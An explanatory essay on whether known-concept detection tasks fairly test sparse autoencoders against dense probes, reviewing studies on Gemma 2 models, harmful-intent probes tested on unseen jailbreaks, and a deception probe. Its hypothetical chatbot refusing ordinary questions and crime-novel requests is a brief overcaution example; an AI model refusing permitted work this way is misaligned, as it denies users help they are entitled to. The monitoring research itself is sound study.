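# Are Known-Concept Detection Tasks Unfair Tests of Unsupervised Interpretability Methods?

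## Background: probes, sparse autoencoders and labelled concepts

Interpretability research tries to explain the behaviour of AI systems, such as language models, from the numbers they compute internally. One common tool is the probe, a classifier trained to detect one chosen concept in those numbers, using examples that people have labelled for that concept. Another is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a neural network that splits the same numbers into thousands or millions of candidate concepts without using labels. Early evaluations of SAEs relied mostly on indirect measures, such as how accurately an SAE can rebuild the original numbers from its candidate concepts. Several teams have since compared SAEs with probes at detecting concepts chosen in advance, and the SAEs have usually performed worse. Some defenders of SAEs reply that these comparisons are unfair because SAEs are meant to find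 concepts that nobody has chosen.

Suppose two auditors examine the same chatbot. The first has to build a filter for harmful requests and has 1,000 prompts labelled "harmful" or "harmless". This auditor can train a classifier on some of the prompts and measure how often it sorts the rest correctly. The second auditor has to find out whether anything is wrong with the chatbot at all. The chatbot might give worse advice to some groups of users, flatter them, or refuse ordinary questions. Even with the same 1,000 prompts, the second auditor has nothing to train on, because a label records whether a concept is present and this auditor does not yet know which concept to look for. A test that supplies labels resembles the first job, and the dispute is over whether its results also apply to the second.

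### Activations and dense probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) uses activations of 3,584 to 5,120 numbers, depending on the model. A single number in an activation seldom has a clear meaning, because it tends to rise and fall with several unrelated things.

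A dense probe gets round this by using all the numbers at once. It is usually a logistic regression, which turns an activation x into a probability p that the concept is present:

p = σ(w·x + b), where σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Here w holds one weight for each number in the activation, w·x is the sum of those numbers after each is multiplied by its weight, and b is a constant offset. The function σ converts the score w·x + b to a probability between 0 and 1, so a score of 2 becomes 0.88 and a score of −2 becomes 0.12. Training adjusts w and b to reduce the average loss over the labelled examples. The loss on each example is −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], where y is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent. When p is 0.88, the loss is about 0.13 if the prompt is harmful and about 2.1 if it is not. Most implementations also penalise large weights.

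Tsatsos trained such probes on XSTest, a public set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts. Many of the safe prompts share alarming words with unsafe ones, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?". Tsatsos averaged each prompt's activations over its last eight tokens and fitted the regression to these averages. Other projects use more labels. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team used 4,046 training examples for a similar harmful-intent probe.

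With different labels, the same procedure yields a probe for a concept other than harm, and a probe for a finer concept needs finer labels. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) fits 55 separate probes, one for each kind of harm on a list that had to be drawn up before any probe could be trained. Each probe uses ten prompts of its kind and ten ordinary instructions as the safe contrast.

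### Sparse autoencoders

SAEs are based on a hypothesis about how models store concepts, which Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) describe in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. A model may represent many more concepts than its activations have dimensions by giving each concept its own direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap. The overlaps cause little interference as long as only a few concepts are present at a time. If this is right, each activation is a weighted sum of a few directions from a long, unknown list, and we can hope to recover the list from many activations.

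The SAE does this in two steps. An encoder turns the activation x into a longer vector z, and a decoder tries to rebuild x from z:

z = ReLU(E(x − a) + c)

x̂ = Dz + a

E and D are matrices of learned weights, a and c are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each entry of z belongs to one latent, a unit of the SAE's dictionary. A latent is active when its entry is above zero, and its direction is the matching column of D. Researchers hope that each latent will track one concept. Dictionaries vary widely in size, and in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained one with 16 million latents on activations from OpenAI's GPT-4.

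Without some further constraint, the SAE could rebuild x by using a little of everything, and the latents would then be no easier to read than the original numbers. The usual training loss therefore has two parts:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first part of the loss is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of all the latents' values multiplied by a constant λ that the researcher sets. Suppose a single latent has a direction of length one and an ideal value of 3, meaning that 3 would rebuild its share of the activation exactly. At value z the loss is (3 − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = 3 − λ/2. With λ = 1, the latent settles at 2.5. The penalty switches weak latents off, so with the same λ, a latent with an ideal value of 0.4 settles at zero.

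The penalty also shrinks the latents that should be strongly active. Gao and colleagues avoided this with a TopK encoder, z = TopK(E(x − a)), which keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. The loss is then just the reconstruction error, and the researcher chooses the number of active latents directly instead of searching for a λ that produces it.

In supervised learning, each training example comes with the answer the system should give, and the loss measures how far the system's output is from that answer. In unsupervised learning, the examples come without answers. A probe is supervised because its loss contains the label y, while an SAE is unsupervised because its loss compares x̂ only with x.

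### From latents to descriptions

The latents in a trained SAE are numbered and have no names. To learn what a latent tracks, somebody has to look at the texts that activate it. When there are millions of latents, researchers have another language model do this.

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) presents a pipeline that writes and scores descriptions of SAE latents. The pipeline first runs the model and the SAE over 10 million tokens of text and records where each latent is active. For each latent, it then gives a language model 40 excerpts of 32 tokens, with the activating tokens marked and their strengths listed, and prompts it for a short description of what they have in common. One latent was active on phrases such as "were forced to retreat" and "want to quickly circle back", and was described as responding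 to words for directional movement or change, often a return or a reversal. Finally, a language model receives only the description and a mixture of new excerpts, and the description is scored by how well the model picks out the excerpts that activate the latent. Paulo and colleagues put the cost of writing the descriptions at $200 per million latents.

A latent's description is a guess based on a sample of excerpts, so it can be wrong. If the excerpts come only from the latent's strongest activations, the description tends to fit those and overlook the weaker ones. A sample spread evenly across all strengths can produce a description too vague to use. Gao and colleagues discuss a case from earlier work in which a unit was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but a description covering every use of "stop" still scored highly. More recent systems try to catch such errors by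 testing descriptions against the latent. *SAGE* (2025) has a language model propose several descriptions, test them on the SAE and revise them over several rounds. *SAEExplainer* (2026) trains a language model to write descriptions, using the latent's measured activations to decide which ones to reinforce. These details matter a good deal to an auditor, who reads the description and may never look at the latent itself.

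### The appeal for auditing

An SAE with descriptions provides a long list of candidate concepts that no one had to specify. The idea that such a list could help with safety is older than the SAEs now in use. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) argued in *Toy Models of Superposition* that enumerating all of a model's features, roughly the concepts it represents, would help to catch "unknown unknowns". With a full list, one could make claims about every feature at once, for example that no deception-related feature takes part in certain computations. They did not expect to show that a model has no feature for deception, since a model that represents the world will represent deception too.

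*Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) gives another reason to distrust searches that begin with a hypothesis. A layer of an image model may have separate detectors for snouts, fur and eyes but none for dogs' heads. A probe trained on labelled pictures of dogs will still succeed there, because those features together predict a dog very well, and the researcher will conclude that the layer contains a dog detector. Studying the parts first, without a theory of what they should be, is meant to prevent this mistake. Olah called the larger plan of using a complete set of features to support claims about all of a model's behaviour "highly speculative".

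An auditor can use a set of concepts that is far from complete. The second auditor in the example above wants leads, so a partial list is enough if it includes the right concept and the auditor can find it.

### Detection and discovery

*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of test by whether the concept is an input to the method or its output. In a known-concept detection task, the test's designer names the concept on which the method will be scored and supplies labelled examples of it. In a discovery test, the designer withholds the concept and the method has to produce it.

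The six prompts below can serve for either. The first comes from XSTest; the others, and the chatbot's refusals, are invented for illustration.

| Prompt | Contains a violent verb | Chatbot refused |
|---|---|---|
| How can I kill a Python process? | yes | yes |
| How do I shoot a portrait in dim light? | yes | yes |
| How long should I beat egg whites? | yes | yes |
| How can I restart a Python process? | no | no |
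| How do I light a portrait indoors? | no | no |
| How long should I whisk egg whites? | no | no |

In a detection task, the designer names the concept, here "contains a violent verb", provides the labels in the middle column, and asks for the labels on a new set of prompts. A dense probe learns its weights from the six activations and the six labels. An SAE can be tested on the same task with an SAE probe, a supervised classifier that learns from the same labels but reads only one or a few latents of the SAE, which was itself trained without labels. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) averaged each latent separately over the "yes" and "no" prompts, kept the k latents with the largest gap between the two averages, and fit a logistic regression to those. Gao and colleagues fit a separate classifier to each latent and kept the one with the lowest loss.

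In a discovery test, the designer hides the middle column and doesn't mention verbs. The method gets the prompts and the right-hand column, and must identify what leads the chatbot to refuse. The right-hand column contains outcome labels, which record the result to be explained, not the concept that explains it. Some discovery tests withhold these labels too. With an SAE, one could rank the latents by the difference between their average activations on refused and answered prompts, then read the descriptions of the top latents. "Violent verbs" would be a correct answer and "cooking" a wrong one. A label for harm would not help, since all six requests are harmless.

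The detection task and the discovery test use much of the same arithmetic, but their scores reflect different faults. A latent that responds to "kill" and "shoot" but misses "beat" scores lower on detection, though it may still lead to the right answer in discovery if its description is good. A latent that responds to all three verbs can get a perfect detection score with a useless description or none, and then fail at discovery because nobody can tell what it represents.

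The criterion allows discovery tests for any method that outputs a concept, including SAEs and a person reading the prompts. The person would probably do best on a table this small. Peng and colleagues call a concept "unknown" when the investigator cannot specify beforehand that it is the one that answers the question, even if the concept itself is familiar, such as surprise in a news headline.

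## What the detection tests measured and found

Most of the evidence that SAEs do worse than dense probes at known-concept detection comes from three studies published between January and March 2025. All three used Gemma 2, Google's 2024 family of open language models, and Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on those models. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than if the three studies had used unrelated SAEs, and their scores are for SAEs from 2024.

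The studies share a measure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC. To compute it, take every pair made up of one example with the concept and one without. The AUC is the share of pairs in which the classifier gives the higher score to the example with the concept:

AUC = (pairs in the right order + ½ × tied pairs) / (all pairs)

Suppose a probe gives two harmful prompts scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two harmless prompts scores of 0.6 and 0.1. There are four ways to pair a harmful prompt with a harmless one, and only the pair scored 0.4 and 0.6 is in the wrong order, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ordering gives 1. The AUC does not depend on the score at which a filter starts to block prompts, so it makes classifiers easy to compare but does not measure how many harmless prompts a filter in use would block.

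### Adding SAE probes to a set of methods

Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 datasets, each built around a yes-or-no question about a text. Some questions need only a fact, such as whether a named athlete plays basketball. Others are harder, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one statement follows from another. The researchers ran every text through Gemma-2-9B and kept the last token's activation from layer 20, where the dense methods had done best. Choosing that layer may have put the SAEs at a disadvantage, since some concepts could be easier to read from a few latents at another layer.

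The researchers compared SAE probes with five methods that use the whole activation: logistic regression, logistic regression on the few directions along which the activations vary most, a vote among the most similar training examples, a collection of small decision trees, and a small neural network. The SAE probes used 16 or 128 latents from SAEs with about 16,000, 131,000 or 1 million latents.

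With so many SAE probes to try, one of them is likely to beat the dense methods on any given test set by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues guarded against this by asking what a practitioner would gain from having SAE probes available. For each dataset, they followed four steps:

1. Train every dense method, and measure its AUC on validation examples, which are labelled examples that play no part in the final test.
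2. Keep the method with the highest validation AUC and record its AUC on the test examples.
3. Add the SAE probes to the set and choose again by validation AUC.
4. Subtract the test AUC in step 2 from the test AUC of the new choice.

If the new choice is still a dense method, the difference is zero. The difference can also be negative. Suppose logistic regression is the best dense method, with a test AUC of 0.89, and an SAE probe narrowly beats it on the validation examples but reaches a test AUC of only 0.87. Having the SAE probe available would then lower the practitioner's test AUC by 0.02.

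With up to 1,024 training examples per dataset, an SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test AUC fell slightly. The researchers were not surprised, because an SAE loses some information and a dense probe trained on plenty of data leaves little room for improvement. They expected SAEs to do better when the data were poor, since a probe that uses a few meaningful units should be less likely to fit chance patterns in the training set, so they tested four harder conditions.

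| Condition | What the researchers changed | What they compared |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples, in 20 steps | Best method with and without SAE probes in the set |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% of examples with the concept, in 19 steps | Best method with and without SAE probes in the set |
| Label noise | 0% to 50% of training labels flipped, in 11 steps | One SAE probe against logistic regression |
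| Covariate shift | Test texts in a changed form, for 8 tasks | One SAE probe against logistic regression |

The last two conditions needed a direct comparison because the validation examples no longer resembled the test examples, so validation AUC would have been a poor way to choose a method.

SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement in any of the four conditions. The selection rule picked them for up to 40 datasets in some settings, but many of those picks came from the smallest training sets, where several methods had perfect validation scores and the researchers broke ties in favour of the SAE. Including several SAE probes could also have lowered the results, because each one is another chance for a lucky validation score. But the best dense method still beat the best SAE probe when the researchers compared them directly, without the selection step. Experiments on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B,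 with SAEs from a different team, gave the same overall result for ordinary data and for the first three hard conditions.

One covariate-shift task, detecting the phrase "living room", shows how an SAE probe can fail. One latent detected the phrase almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the test texts into French, the latent's AUC fell to 0.64, and it was not active at all on the French phrase. The latent tracked something narrower than the concept in the task, which the English scores could not have revealed.

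Kantamneni and colleagues also tried to explain why Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had reported a slight advantage for SAE probes in 2024. The Anthropic probes read every token of a prompt, taking each latent's highest value anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same on a random sample of their datasets, the share on which SAE probes beat the last-token baseline rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. The SAE probes now had the whole prompt to work with, however, while the baseline still had only its end. The researchers therefore built a dense probe that also reads every token:

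score = Σₜ αₜ (v·xₜ), where αₜ = exp(q·xₜ) / Σₛ exp(q·xₛ)

Here xₜ is the activation at token t. Training sets the vector q, which determines how much weight each token gets, and the vector v, which determines what the probe detects there. When this attention-pooled baseline was available and both sides could choose between whole-prompt and last-token probes, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%. The sample was meant to include 60 datasets, but the three percentages are consistent with 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46, so the differences between them come from only a few datasets.

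Other positive results need separate explanations. Gallifant and colleagues (2025) reported that SAE probes outperformed the baselines on safety-related datasets when they used every latent, pooled over tokens and converted to on or off. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, warns against attributing the disagreement to pooling alone, because the experiments also differ in their latents, classifiers and baselines. Kantamneni and colleagues found that converting latents to on or off made SAE probes worse in their own setting.

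Dense probes have also improved since then. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (January 2026) reported a median AUC of 0.975 for its best probes, against 0.944 for a logistic regression from earlier work. The paper's linear probe reached only 0.814, which the researchers attributed to training settings they had tuned for much larger probes. The logistic regression and the linear probe have nearly the same form but differ by 0.13, so the reliability of a comparison with SAEs depends on how carefully the dense probe was trained.

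### Harmful intent under unseen jailbreaks

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published a more detailed test of a single concept, harmful intent in a user's prompt. Several of the prompts contained jailbreaks, text designed to get past a model's refusals. The label depended only on what the user asked for, so a harmful prompt was still labeled "harmful" even if the jailbreak worked.

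The team used 4,046 examples for training, 1,014 for validation and 3,850 for testing out of distribution, meaning on data unlike the training data. The training set combined harmful requests from one public dataset with ordinary instructions from another. Some of the harmful requests came with one of four jailbreaks, such as a role-play script. Others were embedded in a harmless task, such as counting the words in the request, which made the whole prompt harmless. The out-of-distribution set drew on different datasets and used two jailbreaks and two harmless tasks that were absent from training. A probe that had only learned to spot the training jailbreaks or alarming words should have done badly on this set.

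The dense probe read layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma-2-9B. It had an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation sets and above 0.999 out of distribution.

A probe on a single latent did much worse than the dense probe and could not fit the training set. The Gemma Scope SAEs had not been trained on the model's own replies, so the team suspected that their training had included too little chat data and trained them further on chat conversations. This closed about half of the gap to the dense probe. Probes on five or more latents closed most of the gap, and about 20 latents were enough to fit the training set and do nearly perfectly on new examples of the same kind. These probes still did worse than the dense probe out of distribution. The team had predicted the opposite, reasoning that a few meaningful latents would carry over to new jailbreaks better than thousands of raw activation values.

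Another experiment separated two possible causes. A probe on a few latents might fail because it reads too few of them, or because the SAE has lost the relevant information. An activation x is the sum of the SAE's reconstruction x̂ and an error e, so a dense probe's score splits in the same way:

w·x + b = w·x̂ + w·e + b

Smith and colleagues trained a new dense probe on only x̂, the SAE's reconstruction of the activation, with the same labels and no limit on the number of latents. On new examples similar to the training data, its AUC was only 0.0018 below that of the ordinary dense probe. Out of distribution, it was 0.048 lower with the original SAE and 0.039 lower with the one further trained on chat. With the original SAE, the new probe misordered about one in twenty pairs of positive and negative examples, compared with fewer than one in a thousand for the ordinary probe. The SAE had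 failed to reconstruct some of the information that helped detect unfamiliar jailbreaks.

This loss may be much larger for other concepts. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) applied a similar split to an existing probe for deception and found 26% of the probe's margin in the reconstruction and 74% in the error. The paper presents this probe as a boundary case and recommends checking that a probe's signal survives reconstruction before using latents to explain it.

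The dense probe's near-perfect score should not be generalised either. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, from October 2026, tested dense probes for high-stakes conversations. The best had an AUC of 0.996 on familiar data, but on a different dataset every probe's AUC fell by between 0.20 and 0.28, and the best score was 0.774. McKenzie and colleagues had reached about 0.96 on that dataset in 2025 with a larger model, so model size may explain part of the drop. Smith and colleagues had also cleaned their data before the comparison, using SAE latents to find formatting differences, which probably helped the dense probe too.

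### Concept detection in AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested many concepts with little data for each. It used two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models and drew 500 concepts per layer from the machine-written descriptions of Gemma Scope latents. A language model wrote texts that expressed each concept, and ordinary replies to unrelated instructions served as examples without it. Each concept had 144 labelled training texts, half of them with the concept, and about 72 test texts. The test also contained harder negatives, which used a related word in another sense. For the concept "river banks", a harder negative might mention a savings bank.

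The highest average went to a very simple method called difference-in-means, or DiffMean. It averages the activations h over the texts with the concept and over those without it, and subtracts:

w = mean(h with the concept) − mean(h without the concept)

The score of a new activation is w·h. The table gives the mean AUC over the four layers for the leading methods and the SAE.

| Method | What it received for each concept | Mean AUC |
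|---|---|---|
| DiffMean | 144 labelled texts | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | 144 labelled texts | 0.940 |
| ReFT-r1, which learns one direction for detecting and producing a concept | 144 labelled texts | 0.938 |
| Prompted language model | The concept's description | 0.929 |
| SAE-A, the latent that best separates the training texts | 144 labelled texts | 0.917 |
| Logistic regression on word counts | 144 labelled texts | 0.914 |
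| SAE, the latent that the description came from | The concept's description | 0.695 |

The differences among the top three were not statistically significant. When Wu and colleagues made the concepts rare, so that only about 1% of texts contained them, the ranking of the methods hardly changed.

The two SAE rows use the same dictionaries and differ only in how the researchers chose the latent. Choosing it with labels raised the AUC by 0.222, closing about nine tenths of the gap to DiffMean. Most of the plain SAE's shortfall therefore came from using the wrong latent for the concept. Wu and colleagues partly attribute this to the descriptions, which tend to fit particular words and miss broader ideas.

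The word-count classifier's score is another reason for caution, because it nearly equalled SAE-A's without using the model's activations. The vocabulary of many of the artificial texts must have revealed their concept, so a high score on this benchmark is modest evidence about what a method can find inside a model. AxBench also tests steering, which means changing a model's output by altering its activations. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes the finding that SAEs lose to simple baselines at steering, but its argument does not apply to the detection scores.

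### Who had the labels

Nearly every SAE entry in these results used labels for the concept it was tested on, so the results don't simply compare dense probes that had labels with SAEs that had none.

In the 113-dataset comparison, each SAE probe had the same labelled examples as the dense methods. The researchers used them to choose the probe's latents, fit a weight to each one and set the strength of the penalty on large weights. When they cut the training set to two examples, they did so for both the SAE probes and the dense methods. In the harmful-intent test, the researchers used labels to find the best single latent. They also used labels to choose the latents and fit the weights for the larger SAE probes, and to fit all the weights of the probe on reconstructions, as they did for the ordinary dense probe.

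The SAE probes had the same labels as the dense probes, plus a dictionary already trained on large amounts of unlabelled text. But most of them were at a disadvantage because they could use only a few latents, while the dense probes could use the full activation vector.

The one exception is in AxBench, where neither the plain SAE nor the prompted language model received labelled texts. Both were given the same description of the concept to detect, and that description fixed the SAE's latent in advance. The prompted model scored 0.929 and the SAE scored 0.695. The prompted model read the texts themselves, so this does not compare two ways of reading activations. Still, the lack of labels cannot be the whole reason for the plain SAE's low score.

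None of the three studies required a method to work out which concept was being tested. Newer benchmarks don't require this either. *MAxBench* (September 2026) scores every latent by how well it separates examples with a concept from examples without it, and keeps the top ones. *Beyond SAEs* (October 2026) compares a new kind of dictionary with SAEs on the same 113 tasks, using the one or five latents that best separate the classes.

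### Detection results from 2026

The concepts in the 2025 tests were human categories, which a model may not store as single units. *SynthSAEBench* (February 2026) avoids this problem by building artificial activations from features that the researchers choose. Its score, F1, runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of occurrences that the method detects. On the 4,096 most common features, logistic regression probes had a mean F1 of 0.974, while the best type of SAE peaked at about 0.88. The SAE scored lower even though the targets were exactly the units it was supposed to recover. But the probes had correct labels for well over a million activations, which few investigators could obtain.

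The gap can be much smaller with another unsupervised method. In May 2026, *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* introduced a dictionary that divides activations into regions without using labels. On AxBench's concepts at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, it had a mean AUC of 0.937, compared with 0.911 for SAE-A, 0.946 for DiffMean and the linear probe, and 0.965 for ReFT-r1. The researchers used labels only to choose a region for each concept, which is the same help SAE-A received. The result covers one layer of a small model, but it is evidence that unsupervised methods don't have to do badly at detection, so the 2025 scores are better read as results about particular SAEs.

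In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested how much of such a score comes from the dictionary and how much from using labels to choose a latent. They used SAEs that were only partly able to learn. In one version, the latents' directions stayed at random values throughout training. In another, the encoder's weights stayed random, which largely fixed in advance when each latent would be active. For each concept, the researchers used labels to choose the best latent and measured how accurately it sorted new examples. Across their experiments, the partly random SAEs reached an accuracy of 0.69, compared with 0.72 for fully trained SAEs and 0.50 for guessing. In one setting, the version with random directions and the trained SAE both reached 0.70.

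Korznikov and colleagues attribute the result to the size of the dictionary. Among tens of thousands of latents, a few will correlate with almost any concept by chance, and labels make it possible to find them. A latent chosen this way can still be a useful detector, since it has to work on new examples. But its score is poor evidence that training the SAE isolated the concept, and the same caution applies to the regions in Exemplar Partitioning.

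*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, May 2026) examined the reliability of scores from a widely used suite of SAE benchmarks, which now includes a version of the 113-dataset test. Chanin ran each benchmark five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed. With five latents per concept, the 113-dataset version had an average accuracy of 0.800 and a standard deviation of 0.002, so a difference of about 0.008 between two single runs is reliable. The suite's older version, which has five datasets, needs a difference of about 0.035 with one latent per concept. Korznikov and colleagues used a test of this older kind. Their gap of 0.03 is below that threshold, although they repeated some runs with three seeds.

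Chanin also checked the scores against artificial data with known features. SAEs that had recovered the features better generally scored higher on probing tasks, which is some reason to trust this kind of test. But when probes could use 16 latents to detect a single feature, they were more than 99% accurate on nearly every SAE, including some that had recovered the features much less well than others. On the 113 real datasets, the 16-latent score did not reliably identify the best of four similar SAE designs. Chanin trained each design three times from different random starts, and a different design scored highest each time.

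The 113-dataset test was the most reliable benchmark in the audit among those meant to measure an SAE's overall quality without relying on reconstruction. It can distinguish SAEs that differ greatly, but it is poor at detecting small improvements in design. Chanin compared SAEs only with one another and did not rerun the dense probes, so the audit does not change the gap that Kantamneni and colleagues measured in 2025.

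## Whether labels make the comparison unfair

The SAE probes in these studies learned from the same labels as the dense probes, so the charge of unfairness can't be that only one side had labels. The charge is that supplying labels to anyone changes the job. Peng and colleagues make the fullest version of the argument, which has three premises and a conclusion:

1. SAEs are most useful for finding concepts that nobody has specified.
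2. A known-concept detection task specifies the target concept and supplies labelled examples of it.
3. This removes the step at which an SAE could help most, which is proposing the concept.
4. So an SAE's defeat on such a task is weak evidence about how useful SAEs are.

Peng and colleagues regard detection as an important problem and leave open the possibility that SAEs will get better at it. They don't call the tests unfair, but some people in online discussions have. A commenter under the post by Smith and colleagues thought the harmful-intent experiment was unfair because it started from a well-defined human concept and then looked for it inside the model. The commenter was interested in SAEs because they might find the concepts the model actually uses. The interpretability researcher Tom McGrath made a related point when he called unsupervised learning "the only way to actually learn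 something new" in an exchange on X, which Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, copied into the comments.

Naming the concept matters more here than supplying the labels, because labels are easy to get once the concept has a name. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) fitted a direction for harmful intent from 100 labelled examples of each class and reached an average AUC of 0.982 across 12 language models. Researchers who know the task can also write a prompt for it. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) tests whether such a prompt makes the relevant concept easier to read from the activations, especially when labels are few. A test that named the concept without supplying labels would therefore still be a detection task.

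Peng and colleagues also point out that a latent's errors matter less when it is used to suggest a hypothesis than when it is used to detect a known concept. Suppose a latent suggests that surprise in a headline predicts clicks. An investigator can label the headlines for surprise directly and test the prediction against those labels, without using the latent again. The test works even if the latent missed a third of the surprising headlines. In a detection task, each of those misses is an error in the final result.

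This is a good reason to tolerate unreliable latents in discovery, but it applies only to concepts the SAE has a latent for. If the SAE has no latent for a concept, the investigator has nothing to check and may never learn that the concept is missing.

### Information lost in the dictionary

SAEs are also at a technical disadvantage in detection tasks. Peng and colleagues argue that a reconstruction contains strictly less information than the original activation, so there is less to predict a concept from. The commenter under Smith and colleagues' post made the same argument.

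The general result behind it is the data-processing inequality. Let y be the label, x the activation, z the SAE's latents and x̂ the reconstruction. The mutual information I(y; x) is the average amount by which knowing x reduces our uncertainty about y. The SAE computes z from x alone, and x̂ from z alone, so

I(y; x̂) ≤ I(y; z) ≤ I(y; x)

Suppose a concept is present in half of all prompts, so there is one bit of uncertainty about whether a given prompt contains it. If the activation fully determines whether the concept is present, I(y; x) is 1 bit. If the best guess from the latents has a one-in-ten chance of being wrong on every prompt, I(y; z) is about 0.53 bits, and no processing of the latents can recover the other 0.47 or so.

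The inequality allows an SAE to lose information but doesn't require it to. When an L1 penalty shrinks a latent's value from 3 to 2.5, the reconstruction gets worse, but no information is lost, because anyone who knows the size of the penalty can work out the original value. An SAE may also lose only details unrelated to the concept. In the harmful-intent experiment, the loss was tiny on familiar kinds of prompt and noticeable only on new jailbreaks.

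For a probe on a single latent, the disadvantage follows from the formula for the encoder. Latent i has the value

zᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·(x − a) + cᵢ)

where eᵢ is row i of the encoder matrix E. For any threshold t of zero or more, zᵢ is above t exactly when

eᵢ·x + (cᵢ − eᵢ·a − t) > 0

This is a dense probe with weights w = eᵢ and offset b = cᵢ − eᵢ·a − t. A dense probe can therefore separate any two groups of prompts that a threshold on one latent can separate, if training finds the right weights. The same is true of the Gemma Scope SAEs, which use a variant of ReLU that also sets small positive values to zero. It isn't true of TopK encoders, because a TopK latent's value also depends on how many other latents are larger.

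A probe on several SAE latents can learn some functions that a linear probe can't, which contradicts the commenter's broader claim that SAE probes in general can learn only some of the functions that a linear probe can learn. Suppose one direction in the activation records temperature as a number s, from −3 for freezing to 3 for scorching, and temperature appears nowhere else. The SAE has a latent for heat, ReLU(s − 1), and a latent for cold, ReLU(−s − 1). Their sum is 2 at both extremes and 0 in mild weather, so it detects extreme temperatures. A linear score ws + b can't be high at both ends and low in the middle, because its value at s = 0 is always halfway between its values at −3 and 3.

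### Why scarce data might have helped SAEs

Restricting the choice of functions can help when there are few examples. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* (March 2025), Kantamneni and Engels expected that under difficult conditions this advantage would outweigh the information lost in the SAE.

This was reasonable because the dense probe had too few examples to determine its weights. An activation in Gemma-2-9B has 3,584 numbers, while the largest training sets in the 113-dataset comparison had 1,024 examples. With fewer examples than numbers, a linear classifier can almost always fit any labels, including random ones. The dense probe therefore depends on its penalty on large weights to pick a sensible solution from the many that fit.

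A probe on a single latent is far more restricted. The latent's values put n examples in order, and the threshold can go in only n + 1 places. With 100 examples and 16,000 latents, single-latent probes can produce at most 16,000 × 101, or about 1.6 million, of the roughly 10³⁰ possible ways to label the examples. If one of these matches the true labels, it is unlikely to be luck. With 10 examples, there are only 1,024 possible labellings and up to 176,000 pairs of latent and threshold, so a latent could easily match by luck.

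An SAE probe should therefore do best when there are enough examples to identify the right latent but too few to train a good dense probe. The training sets in the 113-dataset comparison probably included that range, yet adding SAE probes did not meaningfully improve average performance. The information argument can't explain this by itself, because it is consistent with SAEs winning when data are scarce. Dense probes may need so few labels that the favourable range is very narrow, as Llorente-Saguer's result suggests, or the SAEs may have lacked latents that matched the concepts.

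### A latent that fits the model better than the labels

An SAE may match the labels poorly even if it captures the model's concepts accurately. The commenter imagined an SAE with a latent for "schmarmful intent", the model's own version of harmful intent, which has a 0.98 correlation with the benchmark's version. A probe on that latent would lose points wherever the two versions differ. But the model's version would help explain the model's behaviour, and the commenter thought interpretability researchers should care about it more.

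Suppose people label 1,000 prompts, half of them as harmful. One latent perfectly tracks the chatbot's own concept of harm, and the chatbot refuses a prompt exactly when that latent is active. The latent agrees with the human labels on 900 prompts. The exceptions are 50 requests for help with crime novels, which activate the latent, and 50 requests for help with investment scams, which do not. A dense probe trained on the human labels agrees with them on 980.

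| | Agrees with human labels | Agrees with the chatbot's refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Latent | 90% | 100% |
| Dense probe | 98% | 88% to 92% |

The dense probe wrongly predicts the chatbot's response to between 80 and 120 prompts, depending on how many of its 20 errors are among the 100 prompts on which the people and the chatbot differ. The total is 80 if all of them are and 120 if none are. Either way, the latent predicts the refusals better than the probe, even though it does worse on the detection task. An auditor who read the prompts that activate the latent could also find out that the chatbot refuses to help with crime novels.

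The commenter suggested testing SAEs on the model's future behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse a prompt it has only partly read. This would remove the mismatch between human labels and the model's concepts, but SAEs still might not outperform dense probes. A dense probe could also be trained on the refusals, and because it can copy any threshold on a single ReLU latent, it could match the latent's predictions given enough examples. The latent would still have a description that an auditor could read, an advantage that a prediction score doesn't measure.

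It is unclear how often real models differ from people in this way. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, also worry that concepts chosen by people may not match a model's internal computations. But the dense probe for harmful intent transferred almost perfectly to datasets from other sources. Smith and colleagues admit that this would be surprising if harmful intent were just a fuzzy category that depended on the labelers' values. Gemma 2's activations evidently contain something very close to the human concept, whether or not the SAE has a latent for it.

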